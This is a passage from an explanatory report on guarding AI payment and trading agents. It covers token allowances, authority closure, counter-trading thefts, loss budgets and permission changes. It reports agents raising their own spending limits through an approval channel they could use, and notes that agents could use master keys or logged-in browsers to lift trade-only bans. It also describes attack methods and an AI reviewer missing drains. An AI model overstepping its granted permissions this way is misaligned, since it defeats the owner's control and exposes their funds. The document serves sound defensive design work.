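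In Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, the signed message contains a fingerprint of the payment's terms, including the merchant, but not the merchant's address itself. A list containing only the protocol's contract would allow payments to every merchant who uses the protocol. To tell merchants apart, the wallet needs the full terms and has to check that they produce the same fingerprint.

Customers of an exchange may share a deposit address. On some networks, the exchange tells their deposits apart by a tag or memo, a short code that the sender attaches. Payward, Kraken's parent company, gives XRP and XLM as examples. If the owner's list contains only the address, an attacker with an account at the same exchange could get the agent to send money to that address with the attacker's tag. The transfer would go through because the address is approved, and the exchange would credit the attacker.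 The owner should therefore approve the address and tag together. Kraken lets customers save a tag as part of an entry.

Finally, a thief may steal the key to an approved address, such as a supplier's. The list doesn't show who controls an address, so the agent would keep sending payments there. With ordinary transfers, the owner loses only what the agent sends after the theft, and a spending limit caps that amount. The owner can lose more if the agent gave the supplier a token allowance, because the thief can then take money without waiting for a payment.

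### How an approved spender can pay anyone

A token allowance is a standing permission, granted on a blockchain, for a named spender to move tokens out of a wallet. Exchanges such as Uniswap need one to collect the tokens that a customer sells. The owner approves a spender and an amount, but not a recipient. The spender chooses the recipient later, when it calls the token contract to move the tokens.

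A permit is a signed message that creates the same allowance. Anyone can submit it to the blockchain, so the owner doesn't have to send a transaction. In an example from You et al., a person tells an agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop for at most 25 USDC by Friday. In response to the shop's request, the wallet signs a permit that names the shop as spender, 25 USDC as the amount and Friday as the deadline.

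Everything on the screen matches the owner's instructions, but Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permit. Once somebody submits it, the allowance lasts until the owner revokes it. A thief who steals the shop's key a month later can send the 25 USDC to any address. You et al. suggest that wallets describe such a permit as "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

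Several other kinds of approval look similar to the owner but allow different things:

| What the wallet signs | Who can receive the tokens | How much | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transfer | The named recipient | The signed amount | Usually at once, but it has no expiry |
| Token allowance, directly or by permit | Anyone the spender chooses | The approved amount, which may be unlimited | Until the owner revokes it |
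| Allowance through Permit2 | Anyone the spender chooses | The approved amount, which may be unlimited | Until the signed expiry |
| ERC-3009 authorisation, which USDC supports | The named recipient | The signed amount, once | Within the signed period |

A list of approved contracts may not stop an agent from letting an unapproved address spend the account's tokens. Circle warns that its contract list checks which contract the agent calls, but not the spender named in an approval. If the owner lists the USDC contract, the agent can approve any spender unless a recipient rule prevents it. Circle's recipient rules cover spenders only for USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC, so owners should be careful about listing other tokens' contracts.

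New rules also do not cancel existing allowances. A spender who already has an allowance can use it without going through Circle, so Circle cannot block the transfer. An owner who adds a list to an existing wallet should first revoke any allowances the wallet no longer needs.

### Authority closure

You et al. define the authority closure of a signed message or transaction as every series of transfers out of the wallet that anyone holding that message or transaction could cause. The closure includes transfers by a dishonest merchant, or by a thief who gets the merchant's key after the purchase. This definition applies the distinction between permission and authority to a single signature.

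The owner's instructions, which they call a mandate, specify a blockchain, a token, a set of payees Y, a total cap κ and a period from t₀ to t₁. A series of transfers obeys the mandate M if every transfer uses the right token and blockchain, goes to a payee in Y and happens within the period, and if the amounts add up to at most κ. A signed object σ respects the mandate if

Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧

where Auth(σ) is the authority closure and ⟦M⟧ is the set of all series that obey the mandate. In the coffee example, Y contains only the shop's address, κ is 25 USDC and t₁ is Friday. The permit's closure includes a payment of 25 USDC to a thief next month, which has the wrong recipient and the wrong date, so the permit breaks the mandate.

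Simulating the purchase would not reveal this, because a simulation follows one possible use of the signature, and signing a permit doesn't change any balance. Checking the payment against the merchant's own request would not reveal it either if the merchant is cheating.

Closure, a program by You et al., works out the blockchain, token, possible recipients, largest total amount and possible times that a signature allows. It accepts the signature only if all of these fit the mandate. It relies on a register of contracts whose code is known, and it refuses anything that depends on an unknown contract.

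### Testing the checks

To test Closure against other checks, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 kinds. Some followed their mandates, while others contained faults such as a look-alike payee, a deadline that was too late or a misplaced decimal point in the amount.

They then tried to misuse each object on local copies of the relevant contracts. An attack program could take up to eight steps, such as submitting a permit, waiting 30 days and spending the allowance. They ran programs that targeted particular weaknesses, plus 20 random programs per object, for a total of 62,979 runs. An object counted as violating if any program made a transfer outside its mandate, and 1,680 of the 2,130 objects did.

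| Check | Violating objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulate it and look for leftover allowances | 630 |
| Compare the displayed payee, amount, token and blockchain | 570 |
| Compare those fields and the expiry | 295 |
| Address allowlist, with checks on amount, token and blockchain | 646 |
| Closure | 0 |

Closure also accepted all 450 good objects, while the address allowlist refused 108 of them. The allowlist in this test was modelled on the transaction checks that owners can add to Safe, a widely used smart account.

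Combining the address allowlist with checks that compared the fields and expiry still missed 265 violating objects. In 90 of these, the approved payee was the spender and could send the tokens elsewhere, as in the coffee example. One was a permit for 285.09 USDC, which an attack program spent 30 days after the mandate expired.

Of the other 175 violations, 90 involved a signature that became valid too early. In another 30, the wallet had authorised the same payment twice, as might happen when an agent retries. The remaining 55 broke the mandate by only a second or a few of the token's smallest units. The total of 265 includes some trivial violations, but the 90 are serious because every displayed detail was correct.

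An owner might not care where an approved shop sends its money, so You et al. also tried a looser definition, under which a transfer counts as a payment to the shop if the shop chose the recipient. Only 60 of the 1,680 objects became acceptable under it. Permits still failed because the allowance has no expiry, and a thief with the shop's key would count as the shop.

The possible loss depended more on what the signature allowed than on the price of the purchase. In a separate run, the wallets held realistic balances, including 2,000 USDC. The 90 objects with unlimited allowances led to losses of $2,000 each, or $180,000 in total, although no mandate allowed more than $500.

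Closure's perfect score is partly due to the test's design, because the same researchers wrote the checker and the attacks and chose the faults. They also ran a fuzzer, which generates its own sequences of actions. It caught 49 of the 56 violating objects it tried and found no violations in objects that Closure had accepted. In two trial purchases with standard x402 software, Closure allowed approved payments of 25 USDC and refused payments to a different payee. In the second trial, it also refused a request for 26 USDC.

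The results depend on several assumptions:

- Nobody has stolen the owner's own key.
- The token contracts and the other contracts on Closure's register work as their code specifies.
- The wallet has the correct mandate, including the merchant's real address.
- An ordinary transfer happens as soon as the wallet signs it. On a real network, a transfer can wait, and it has no expiry.
- The wallet has no other outstanding signatures or allowances, except approvals of Permit2, which moves tokens only with a further signature.

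The researchers generated the objects in the test, so the numbers do not measure how often real agents sign something dangerous. The test covered payments, not trades. Closure would reject a call to an unrecognized swap function, and it has no rule requiring that the wallet get fair value in return.

### Name, cap and expire

An approval is safe to give an agent only if it fixes the final recipient, the total amount and the time at which the money can move. You et al. proved that, under their assumptions, a signed object that leaves any of these open cannot enforce a mandate with fixed payees, a cap and an expiry. Adding the right merchant to a list of approved addresses does not make an ordinary allowance safe, because the allowance has no recipient field to check against the list.

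The cap has to limit the total across all uses of the approval, because daily limits add up and signing twice for one $25 purchase allows $50 in spending. The time limit has to apply to the transfer itself, not just to the submission of a permit. In smart account delegations, fixing the recipient is not enough if the agent can still grant allowances, because the approved recipient could receive an allowance and use it to send funds anywhere.

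Agents can already make payments with a fixed recipient, amount and expiry. *Signed but Unbound* (You et al.) sampled 26,653 USDC payments on Base, an Ethereum-based network from Coinbase, all made with ERC-3009 authorisations. Anyone who held the signature could have submitted 98.7 percent of them, but could not have changed the recipient or amount, or used the signature after it expired. Because the sample contained only this kind of payment, it does not show how often agents grant allowances instead.

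Trading on a blockchain is more awkward because it usually requires an allowance. Besides fixing the recipient of each swap, the owner can reduce the risk by approving only the exchange's known contract, limiting the allowance to what the agent needs, and setting it to expire if the exchange supports that.

### Paying someone new

The main objection to a list is that it blocks useful payments to new parties. An agent that finds a better data supplier cannot buy from it until the owner adds the supplier's address. In the markets between agents that Gong describes, this could happen many times a day. A list would also have stopped all of Lobstar Wilde's gifts to strangers, including the small ones its owner was happy with.

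A wallet can ask the owner to approve payments to unlisted recipients instead of refusing them. BitGo's *Create Whitelists*, part of the custody company's documentation, describes both options. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a system that reviews the first payment to any new recipient and sends the owner's device any request that fails a check. An approval request for Lobstar Wilde's largest gift could have shown 52 million tokens next to a plea for about $320, and most owners would have noticed the mismatch.

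These reviews take time. Wang's goal for future tests is to block at least 90 percent of unauthorised transactions while stopping or escalating at most 5 percent of legitimate ones. Even if the system met this goal, an agent that made 200 legitimate payments a day could interrupt its owner ten times a day.

Gong recommends combining approved counterparties with spending caps, time limits and human approval above a certain amount. An owner could let the agent pay unlisted addresses from a small separate wallet for purchases, and restrict the main account to listed addresses.

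The objection matters much less for a trading agent. The exchange settles the trades, so the agent can buy from thousands of strangers without listing any of their addresses. It will probably need only the owner's wallet on the list.

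## How value leaves through permitted trades

An agent can safely trade with strangers on an exchange as long as each one gives something of equal value in return. If the agent pays too much or sells for too little, the account loses the difference to the stranger.

### The arithmetic of a bad price

The loss on a purchase is the quantity times the excess of the price paid over the fair price:

loss = quantity × (price paid − fair price)

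Suppose an agent has a key that cannot withdraw, and the account holds 100,000 USDC. The agent spends all of it on 20,000 tokens at 5 USDC each, when each token is worth 1 USDC. The account now holds tokens worth 20,000 USDC, and the sellers have gained 80,000 USDC in value. The exchange's records show an ordinary purchase.

When the agent sells below the fair price, the account loses the difference times the quantity sold. If the agent sold the same tokens back for 0.10 USDC each, the account would lose another 18,000 USDC and end up with 2,000. The sellers would have their tokens back and could repeat the scheme with another account.

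An accomplice has to be on the other side of the trade to profit from this. An exchange usually fills a large purchase from the cheapest offer upward. In a busy market, there are thousands of honest offers between the fair price and one five times as high. In a thin market there may be only a few, so the accomplice can offer tokens at 5 USDC and wait for the agent's order to use up the cheaper ones. If the accomplice sold 15,000 of the 20,000 tokens in the example, the accomplice would gain 60,000 USDC and bystanders with high offers would gain 20,000.

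The fair price is what the account could get for the tokens in a market that neither the agent nor an accomplice controls. This is easy to look up for ether, but the accomplice may have set the latest price of a token that few people trade.

### Viacoin, March 2018

Thieves tried this on a large scale at Binance. Binance (2018) told customers that the attackers had lured users to fake copies of its website from early January, and in greater numbers from about February 22. The fake web addresses differed from the real one only by dots beneath two letters. The attackers created a trading API key for each account they broke into, then waited.

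Within two minutes on March 7, the attackers used the keys to buy viacoin, a little-traded cryptocurrency, with the victims' bitcoin. The purchases pushed up the price, and 31 accounts that the attackers had stocked with viacoin sold at the peak. Those accounts immediately tried to withdraw the bitcoin, but Binance's risk system had already halted all withdrawals. Binance also froze the attackers' viacoin.

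The statement does not list the keys' permissions. The attackers also had the customers' logins, and would hardly have gone to this trouble if they could have withdrawn the bitcoin directly. Withdrawals probably required something they lacked, such as a code from the customer's phone.

Binance's claim that "no funds have been stolen" was too generous, because in the same statement it acknowledged that some victims' bitcoin had been used to buy viacoin or other coins from traders unconnected with the attack. Binance said it could not reverse those trades, presumably because reversing them would have taken money from people who had sold honestly. Help Net Security's *Binance offers $250,000 for info about hackers who targeted its users* reported that the exchange restored most of the money.

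The bitcoin had already left the victims' accounts, so blocking withdrawals from those accounts could no longer protect it. Freezing withdrawals from the 31 accounts that received the bitcoin kept it within Binance's reach. Binance could do this because both sides of a trade on a centralised exchange have accounts there.

An owner cannot count on such a rescue, because the exchange has to notice the trades before the accomplice withdraws and be willing to stop withdrawals for everyone. On a blockchain exchange, the proceeds arrive at the accomplice's own address as part of the trade, and usually no company can freeze them.

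### 3Commas, 2022

In the 3Commas thefts, exchanges did not stop the money in time. 3Commas runs trading bots, and its customers give it API keys for their exchange accounts. On October 20, 2022, it learned that somebody was using customers' keys to make unauthorized trades on the exchange FTX. The Block's *FTX API keys connected to 3Commas confirmed to have been exploited* (2022) reports that the trades involved a token called DMG.

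3Commas' *Update on investigation into API keys and attacks on exchanges* describes orders meant to drain each customer's balance "with counter-trades", so that the attacker profited from the other side. In this first phase, the attackers opened their own 3Commas accounts and connected other people's API keys to them. A second phase began around October 31, when Binance reported a series of malicious buy and sell orders in the same market. These orders went directly to the exchange, not through 3Commas.

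For two months, 3Commas denied that the keys had come from its systems. It blamed fake websites and malware on customers' computers, and it had some evidence. It had found imitation sites, and some victims had never used 3Commas. It also argued that a real breach would have exposed every key, yet many wealthy customers had lost nothing, and attackers had misused fewer than 0.02 percent of its nearly one million keys. This argument was weak because a thief who has many keys need not use them all at once.

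An anonymous user published 100,000 keys on Twitter, and on December 28 the chief executive of 3Commas confirmed that they came from the company (SiliconANGLE, *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack*, 2022). The leak may not explain every theft, because some customers may have lost their keys to fake websites.

Estimates of the losses cover different groups of victims:

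| Estimate | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | One customer, whose claim The Block could not verify | That customer's account |
| $14.8 million | ZachXBT, an independent blockchain investigator | 44 cases in which the investigator verified who owned the account |
| About $22 million | A group of traders | The group's combined losses |

The best-supported figure is ZachXBT's, which Blockworks' *Crypto Trading Bot Platform 3Commas Rocked By Critical API Leak* reported. It averages about $336,000 per case. ZachXBT said the true number of victims was certainly higher.

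3Commas did not publish the permissions on the stolen keys, but the use of counter-trades suggests that many of them could not withdraw funds. A thief who could withdraw would have no reason to use counter-trades, which lose some of the money to other traders and leave a record of the counterparty.

FTX's founder made a one-time offer of $6 million to compensate victims on his exchange. But Blockworks reported that Binance and 3Commas refused to reimburse a trader known as CoinMamba because they could not verify that anyone had stolen the key. An owner whose agent places ruinous orders could have the same difficulty getting reimbursed, since the exchange receives only valid requests with a valid key.

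### Hijacked brokerage accounts in Japan

The same method works with ordinary shares. In early 2025, criminals began breaking into online brokerage accounts in Japan, selling the customers' holdings and buying thinly traded stocks with the proceeds. Anyone who already held those stocks could then sell them at inflated prices, as The Star's *Hackers manipulate stocks in illicit spree* (2025) explained.

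Japan's Financial Services Agency counted 5,958 illegal transactions worth ¥524 billion ($3.6 billion) in the first five months of the year, according to The Japan Times (2025). These figures measure how much the criminals traded, not how much the customers lost. If criminals sold a customer's ¥1 million of shares and bought ¥1 million of inflated stock that later lost half its value, the customer would lose ¥500,000. The same trades would add ¥2 million to the total if it counts both sales and purchases.

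The criminals had customers' logins rather than trade-only keys. Brokerages usually pay out only to a bank account in the customer's own name, which may explain why the criminals traded instead of withdrawing. If so, this rule blocked withdrawals as an address allowlist with one entry would, and the criminals got around it by trading.

Freezing the profits was also harder than in the Viacoin case. People who had bought a Chinese or American stock in advance could hold it at any brokerage in the world, so the victim's brokerage often had no account to freeze. Some Japanese firms instead stopped accepting purchases of certain stocks. Ten large brokerages planned to pay some compensation.

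None of these thefts involved an AI agent, but an exchange or brokerage would fill the same orders if a manipulated agent placed them.

### Telling theft from bad trading

Public trials have shown that an agent can also lose a lot of money without any theft. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the US startup Nof1, AI models traded real money without human help. For the first season, in October and November 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures on Hyperliquid with up to 20x leverage. Four lost money.

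ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a summary in Chinese, gives somewhat different figures for the four losing models. By either account, the six models together lost between 28 and 30 percent in about 17 days.

In a second round, eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks in four contests, with $10,000 per model in each contest. They lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Some models traded far too much. With the same instructions, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. The two rounds show that an agent can lose half an account in under three weeks when nobody is attacking it. They are poor evidence of how well current models trade, because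 both rounds were short and the models are now a year old.

Another trial, DX Terminal Pro, is closer to the arrangement this argument recommends. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3,505 agents traded their owners' ether for 21 days. The agents could swap among 12 highly speculative tokens, but could not withdraw, change their settings or call other contracts. The system also enforced the owners' limits on trade size and slippage, the difference between a trade's expected and actual price.

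These controls worked, and 99.9 percent of the transactions that passed the checks went through. Most owners probably still lost money. In the most successful group that Barton and colleagues identified, only 41 percent of owners finished in profit. The 87 owners in this group configured their agents through sliders and strategy forms and never used the chat. Each swap cost 2.3 percent in fees, so on about $20 million of trading, roughly $460,000 left the accounts through permitted trades rather than theft.

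The agents also tended to act together. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within an hour. Anyone who can predict a rush like this can buy first and sell to the agents without controlling any of them.

An owner can separate the two kinds of loss by comparing each trade with the fair price at that moment. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 tokens at $1.02 when the fair price is $1.00, and the price later falls to $0.90. The owner has lost $120. Of this, $20 comes from the price the agent paid and $100 from the later fall:

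| Part of the loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bad price | 1,000 × ($1.02 − $1.00) | $20 |
| Later market movement | 1,000 × ($1.00 − $0.90) | $100 |

Losses from counter-trading come mostly from the bad price, which the owner can calculate immediately after the trade. Losses from poor judgement and leverage come mostly from later price movements. This way of telling them apart fails if criminals have already inflated the market price, as they did in Japan, because the agent then pays the market price and the theft looks like an unlucky investment.

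Stop-loss orders, which close a falling position automatically, limit losses from market movements. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied 2,627 trades by four agents that their own company runs. Most trades were simulated with live prices, and 18 percent involved real orders. In the study, 97.5 percent of the agents' gross losses stayed within the stops the agents had declared.

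Following the rules did not make the agents profitable. The busiest one kept to its stops and lost an average of 0.043 percent per trade over 1,507 trades. The company's software also executed stops only when a certain setting was on, and that setting was off for nearly two weeks in August.

### Liquid markets and price limits

The simplest defence against counter-trading is to let the agent trade only in busy markets. Binance believed its attackers chose viacoin because so few people traded it. An owner who allows only bitcoin, ether and shares in large companies gives up some opportunities but makes this kind of theft much more expensive.

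On a blockchain, the owner has to restrict the route a trade takes as well as the tokens traded. Many blockchain exchanges hold tokens in pools funded by liquidity providers, and a trader swaps with the pool instead of with another person. Enzyme's *Known Risks & Mitigations*, written for a system of investment funds on Ethereum, warns that a fund manager could trade one reputable token for another through an intermediate pool that only the manager has funded. Any sensible list of approved tokens would include both the token sold and the token bought, and the manager would keep what the fund lost in the intermediate pool.

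This is another reason to allow only Uniswap's single-pool function, exactInputSingle. The owner should also fix the function's fee field, because Uniswap has a separate pool for each fee level. If the agent could choose the fee, it could pick a nearly empty pool, where even a modest purchase moves the price a lot.

A price limit blocks any trade priced too far from a reference price. With a limit of 2 percent, the agent in the first example could pay at most 1.02 USDC per token. Its 100,000 USDC would buy at least 98,039 tokens, and the account would lose at most 1,961 USDC instead of 80,000.

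The limit has to come from a source the agent cannot influence, unlike the minimum on Uniswap, which the agent fills in. The reference price also has to come from outside the market where the trade takes place. If a venue compares each order only with the last trade, an accomplice can raise the price by 2 percent at a time, and 82 steps would multiply it by five. An owner can take a reference price for ether from many exchanges, but an obscure token may trade on only one.

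Some slippage limits are too loose to help. Owners in DX Terminal Pro could set slippage tolerance from 0.1 to 50 percent. At 50 percent, a trade could lose half its value and still pass the check.

A cap on order size protects well against an extra zero in an order or a single disastrous purchase. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) proposes a layer of software between the agent and the exchange that holds each request to budgets for leverage, order size, order rate and slippage. The layer can allow, block or reduce a request. For instance, if the agent requests 10x leverage and the budget allows 3x, the layer can submit the order at 3x.

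The paper proves a limit on the loss from a single step, assuming that a small change in a trade's size or leverage cannot cause a huge change in its loss. It calls this limit weak but robust. The limit does not cover what happens over many such steps.

### Why a limit on each trade does not limit the total

If an agent loses a fraction r of the balance on each trade, the share left after n trades is (1 − r)ⁿ. A 1 percent loss on a single trade doesn't look alarming, but after 70 such trades the owner keeps 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.495 of the balance, or slightly less than half.

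The table shows what remains of $10,000:

| Loss per trade | After 10 trades | After 70 trades | After 200 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $9,900 | $9,320 | $8,190 |
| 1 percent | $9,040 | $4,950 | $1,340 |
| 2 percent | $8,170 | $2,430 | $180 |

DX Terminal Pro prompted each agent for a decision 12 to 15 times an hour, so an agent that traded every time would make 70 trades in five or six hours. Fees alone can cause similar losses. At 2.3 percent per swap, an agent that kept swapping its whole balance would lose half of it in 30 swaps, even if prices never moved.

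Tighter limits per trade slow the loss but also block honest trades, because every trade costs something. A cap on total trading, such as Coinbase's optional 24-hour limit, doesn't stop losses from accumulating, because it renews each day. The owner needs a limit on cumulative losses.

### Enzyme's cumulative limit

Enzyme built such a limit for funds whose managers can trade investors' money. Whenever a trade returns less value than it sends out, the fund's contract adds the difference to a running total, and it blocks any trade that would push the total over the fund's tolerance. The total shrinks at a constant rate that would take it from the full tolerance to zero in seven days.

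Suppose a fund has a tolerance of 10 percent and a dishonest manager loses the full 10 percent in one trade. The manager cannot lose any more at that moment. A day later, the running total of losses has fallen by a seventh of the tolerance, so the manager can lose about another 1.4 percent.

The documentation for *enzyme.policy*, in the developer library web3-ethereum-defi, describes the effect as letting a fund "bleed only 10% a week". The loss can be larger in the first week, because a manager who took 10 percent at the start and then used the allowance as it returned could take nearly a fifth of the fund in seven days.

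Enzyme's limit is meant to slow theft by managers until investors notice and leave. *Known Risks & Mitigations* explains that stopping theft entirely would be extremely difficult without restricting managers too much. The limit works only if somebody is watching, so an owner who checks an agent's account once a month would get little benefit from a limit that renews every week.

Enzyme now makes a weaker claim about the same limit. *Operations Control*, part of its user documentation, describes the limit as a guardrail against mistakes, "not protection against a malicious or compromised Asset Manager", so an owner should not rely on it as the only defence against a hijacked agent.

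The calculation also depends on the prices the contract uses. If the contract overvalues a worthless token, the agent can buy that token from an accomplice and the contract will record no loss. Enzyme therefore suggests that owners exclude assets with unreliable prices. It also exempts trades from the limit if they go through systems that its council has judged impossible for a manager to exploit, so the owner depends on that judgement too.

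Another approach is to measure the fund's value instead of individual trades. ChainSecurity's *Sulu Extensions XV*, an audit of Enzyme's code, covers a contract that limits how far a manager can reduce the fund's share price. This could catch losses that a trade-by-trade total misses, but it also needs reliable prices.

### Proof-Gated Signing

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, September 2026) describes a system that combines a price limit on each transaction with a loss budget for the whole session. The paper starts from the fact that a blockchain transaction happens after software checks it, which gives an attacker time to change the price or even the exchange's code. In a sandwich attack, for example, the attacker sees the agent's pending purchase, buys first to push up the price, and sells right after the agent has paid more.

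The agent proposes transactions but does not hold the key. A separate program, the guard, holds it and handles each proposal in five steps:

1. It runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records the effects on the wallet.
2. It refuses if money would go to an unapproved personal address, if an untrusted spender would keep an allowance, or if the wallet would lose ownership of a contract.
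3. It uses a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples to a mathematical statement, to look for any price within 0.5 percent of the reference price at which the loss would be too large.
4. It adds conditions to the transaction, such as the least WETH that the wallet must receive. The solver proves that every outcome that meets these conditions also obeys the owner's policy.
5. The wallet, a smart account, executes the transaction and checks the conditions in a single step. If any of them fails, the whole transaction is undone.

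The owner's policy limits the loss on each transaction and the total for the session:

L ≤ sV + f

W + L ≤ W_max

L is the value the wallet loses without explanation, and V is the value it sends out. Both exclude payments to approved recipients. W is the loss so far in the session. In the tests, Ghosh set s to 3 percent, f to $25 and W_max to $5,000.

Suppose ether costs $4,000 and the agent wants to spend 10,000 USDC. The test run returns 2.4875 WETH, worth $9,950, so the expected loss is $50. The guard allows up to 1 percent less WETH than the test run returned, so it requires at least 2.4626 WETH. It then calculates the loss on that minimum at the least favourable prices, with USDC 0.5 percent higher and WETH 0.5 percent lower. The loss would be about $249, which is under the limit of about $326, so the guard signs. If a sandwich attack reduced the amount received to 2.3 WETH, the wallet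 would cancel the trade.

Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful and 120 harmless, and compared it with simpler checks:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | 100 percent | $12.18 million |
| Simulation and policy check, without conditions in the transaction | 57.9 percent | 97.5 percent | $855,000 |
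| Static allowlist | 71.4 percent | 83.3 percent | $558,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6 percent | 97.5 percent | $42,000 |

The simpler checks did worst when something changed between the check and the trade. Simulation missed all 50 scenarios of this kind, the allowlist missed 40, and no attacker gained anything under Proof-Gated Signing. An allowlist helps little here because the exchange is legitimate and only the price has changed.

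Ghosh designed both the system and the scenarios, so the 93.6 percent applies to these attacks and does not predict how the system would fare against real ones. The contracts were simplified and the reference prices never moved. The results are more credible because Ghosh measured harm by what the attackers ended up with, instead of by whether a transaction broke the policy, and added three kinds of attack aimed at the system's own weak points. One of them used a token whose owner could raise its transfer fee to test a flaw that an independent audit had found in the first version.

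All nine failures were slow drains, in which the agent made 20 to 30 swaps with an attacker's pool that paid slightly less than the fair price. Each swap lost about 1.8 percent, which is within the guard's 3 percent limit, so the guard allowed each one. The session budget limited the attackers' gains to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with between $5,700 and $10,800 without a defence. In a tenth scenario, the first swap lost too much and the guard blocked it.

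The allowlist blocked the slow drain completely, but only because the attacker's pool was not on it. If an agent can lose money the same way on an approved exchange, only the loss budget, among these defences, limits the total loss.

Ghosh asked a second AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to review the transactions in 120 of the scenarios, and it also missed the slow drain, approving all five cases it was shown. When it was shown only the proposed calls, it flagged every sandwich attack in advance because the agent had set its minimum to zero. When the attack relied on the exchange's code changing after the check, the reviewer approved it in two of five cases without a simulation and in all five with one. The simulation looked clean because it ran before the change, and this seems to have made the reviewer more likely to approve.

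### Setting a loss budget

A loss budget also stops honest trading if it is too small, because fees and ordinary slippage count toward it. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each. In three, the budget ran out after 23 to 31 transactions, and the guard refused nine legitimate requests. Ghosh suggests making the budget grow with trading volume, or counting only losses beyond the expected cost. Either would interrupt honest agents less often. A budget that grows with volume would also let a dishonest agent lose more by trading more, so it still needs a fixed ceiling.

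The loss budget in Proof-Gated Signing counts value lost in the transactions themselves, so it hardly changes if an agent buys ether at a fair price and ether then falls by 30 percent. An owner who worries about bad bets also needs a limit on how far the account's total value can fall. Such a limit would have stopped the worst models in Alpha Arena much earlier. However, it will sometimes halt an agent during an ordinary dip, and the owner then has to decide whether to sell or keep the remaining positions.

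The budget in Proof-Gated Signing applies to one session. An attacker who can spread a theft over several sessions gets a new $5,000 budget each time, so the owner, not the agent, should control when a session begins.

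## Who can change the permissions

The argument for trade-only access holds only if the agent cannot change the ban on withdrawals. Whether it can depends on the venue's or wallet's procedure for editing its rules.

### Changes that can undo the ban

| Change | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Adding an address to the allowlist | Withdrawals to whoever controls that address |
| Raising a limit | Larger transfers, or larger losses through trades |
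| Issuing a new API key | Wider rights, through a key that still works after the owner cancels the first one |
| Approving another agent | Trading by a second agent that the owner may not know about |
| Upgrading a wallet's code | Replacing all of the wallet's rules at once |

Switching off an allowlist has the same effect as adding every address to it. A thief may also first change the account's email address, so that later warnings go to the thief instead of the owner.

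An attacker can sometimes withdraw funds without changing the permissions, because the list of approved addresses has a gap. On the exchange Bitfinex, owners approve addresses separately for each currency. Bitfinex warns that restricting only bitcoin is not enough, since an attacker could convert the bitcoin to another currency and withdraw that. An agent with permission to trade could make the conversion.

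### Reserving changes for the owner

The most direct safeguard is for the venue to accept permission changes only from a credential the agent doesn't have. On Hyperliquid, for instance, only the master account can approve agents, so an owner who revokes one doesn't have to search for others it might have created. On Coinbase, the owner sets order limits on a settings page, and the agent can only read them.

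Requiring the owner's credential to change the permissions protects against a confused or manipulated agent, and against a thief who copies the agent's key. It fails if the agent can use that credential. For example, an agent that controls a browser in which the owner is logged in may be able to open the settings page and change the permissions.

Storing both keys on one computer creates a similar problem. A sample program in Chainstack's developer guide *Hyperliquid* reads the master account's private key from a file, approves an agent, and saves the agent's key in another file. This is fine for a demonstration, but if the agent later runs on the same computer and can read these files, it could use the master key to withdraw everything. The owner can avoid this by approving the agent from a different computer and copying over only the agent's key.

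Some wallets let an agent request a change, which the owner then has to approve. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) reported that some agents could raise their own spending limit on a Circle wallet when the approval ran through a channel the agents could use. Circle has since added a warning to its documentation against giving an agent unrestricted access to the owner's email.

### Confirmation on a separate device

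A venue can ask the owner to confirm changes on a phone or other device that the agent cannot use. In 2024, customers of the custody company Hex Trust had to approve a new address in a mobile app before the address's waiting period began, according to Hex Trust's *What is Wallet Address Whitelisting?*. A thief who controlled only the customer's computer could request a new address but not approve it. For accounts with several users, Gemini's *Address Book* describes "dual-control approval" of new addresses, which should also stop a dishonest employee from adding one alone.

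A separate device helps only if it shows the owner what they are approving. The largest cryptocurrency theft on record, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, succeeded because the devices used to approve the transaction didn't show what it would do. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion. Bybit kept much of its ether in a Safe smart account that needed approval from at least three people.

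A smart account of this kind stores the address of the program that contains its rules. The attackers altered the web page that Bybit's signers used so that it showed a routine transaction. According to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the transaction they signed replaced the stored address with the address of a malicious program, which gave the attackers control. The signers' hardware wallets, small devices that keep keys offline, did not show everything the transaction would do. Requiring three approvals did not help, because all the signers relied on the same false display.

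A trade-only rule in a smart account would have disappeared in the same way, because the rule is part of the account's code or depends on it. Trail of Bits recommends that signers check each transaction's fingerprint on a second, secure computer. It also suggests blocking the type of call that let the attackers replace the code, delaying large movements of funds, and restricting where funds can go. The delay and the restriction would help an owner only if the signed transaction that replaced the code could not also remove them.

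### Waiting periods

A hold on new withdrawal addresses, like the optional one Binance offers, works only if the exchange also delays requests to turn the hold off. Otherwise a thief could turn it off and use a new address right away.

Gemini's *What is Withdrawal Protection* sets out a wait in both cases, and so does Coinbase's *How does whitelisting in the Address Book work*, which dates from 2024 and covers Coinbase Exchange. The table compares them with Binance's hold:

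| Exchange | Wait before a new address becomes usable | Wait before the protection switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | 24, 48 or 72 hours, if the customer has turned on the hold | None for the hold itself |
| Coinbase Exchange, 2024 | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Gemini, outside the UK, EU and EEA | 7 days | 7 days |

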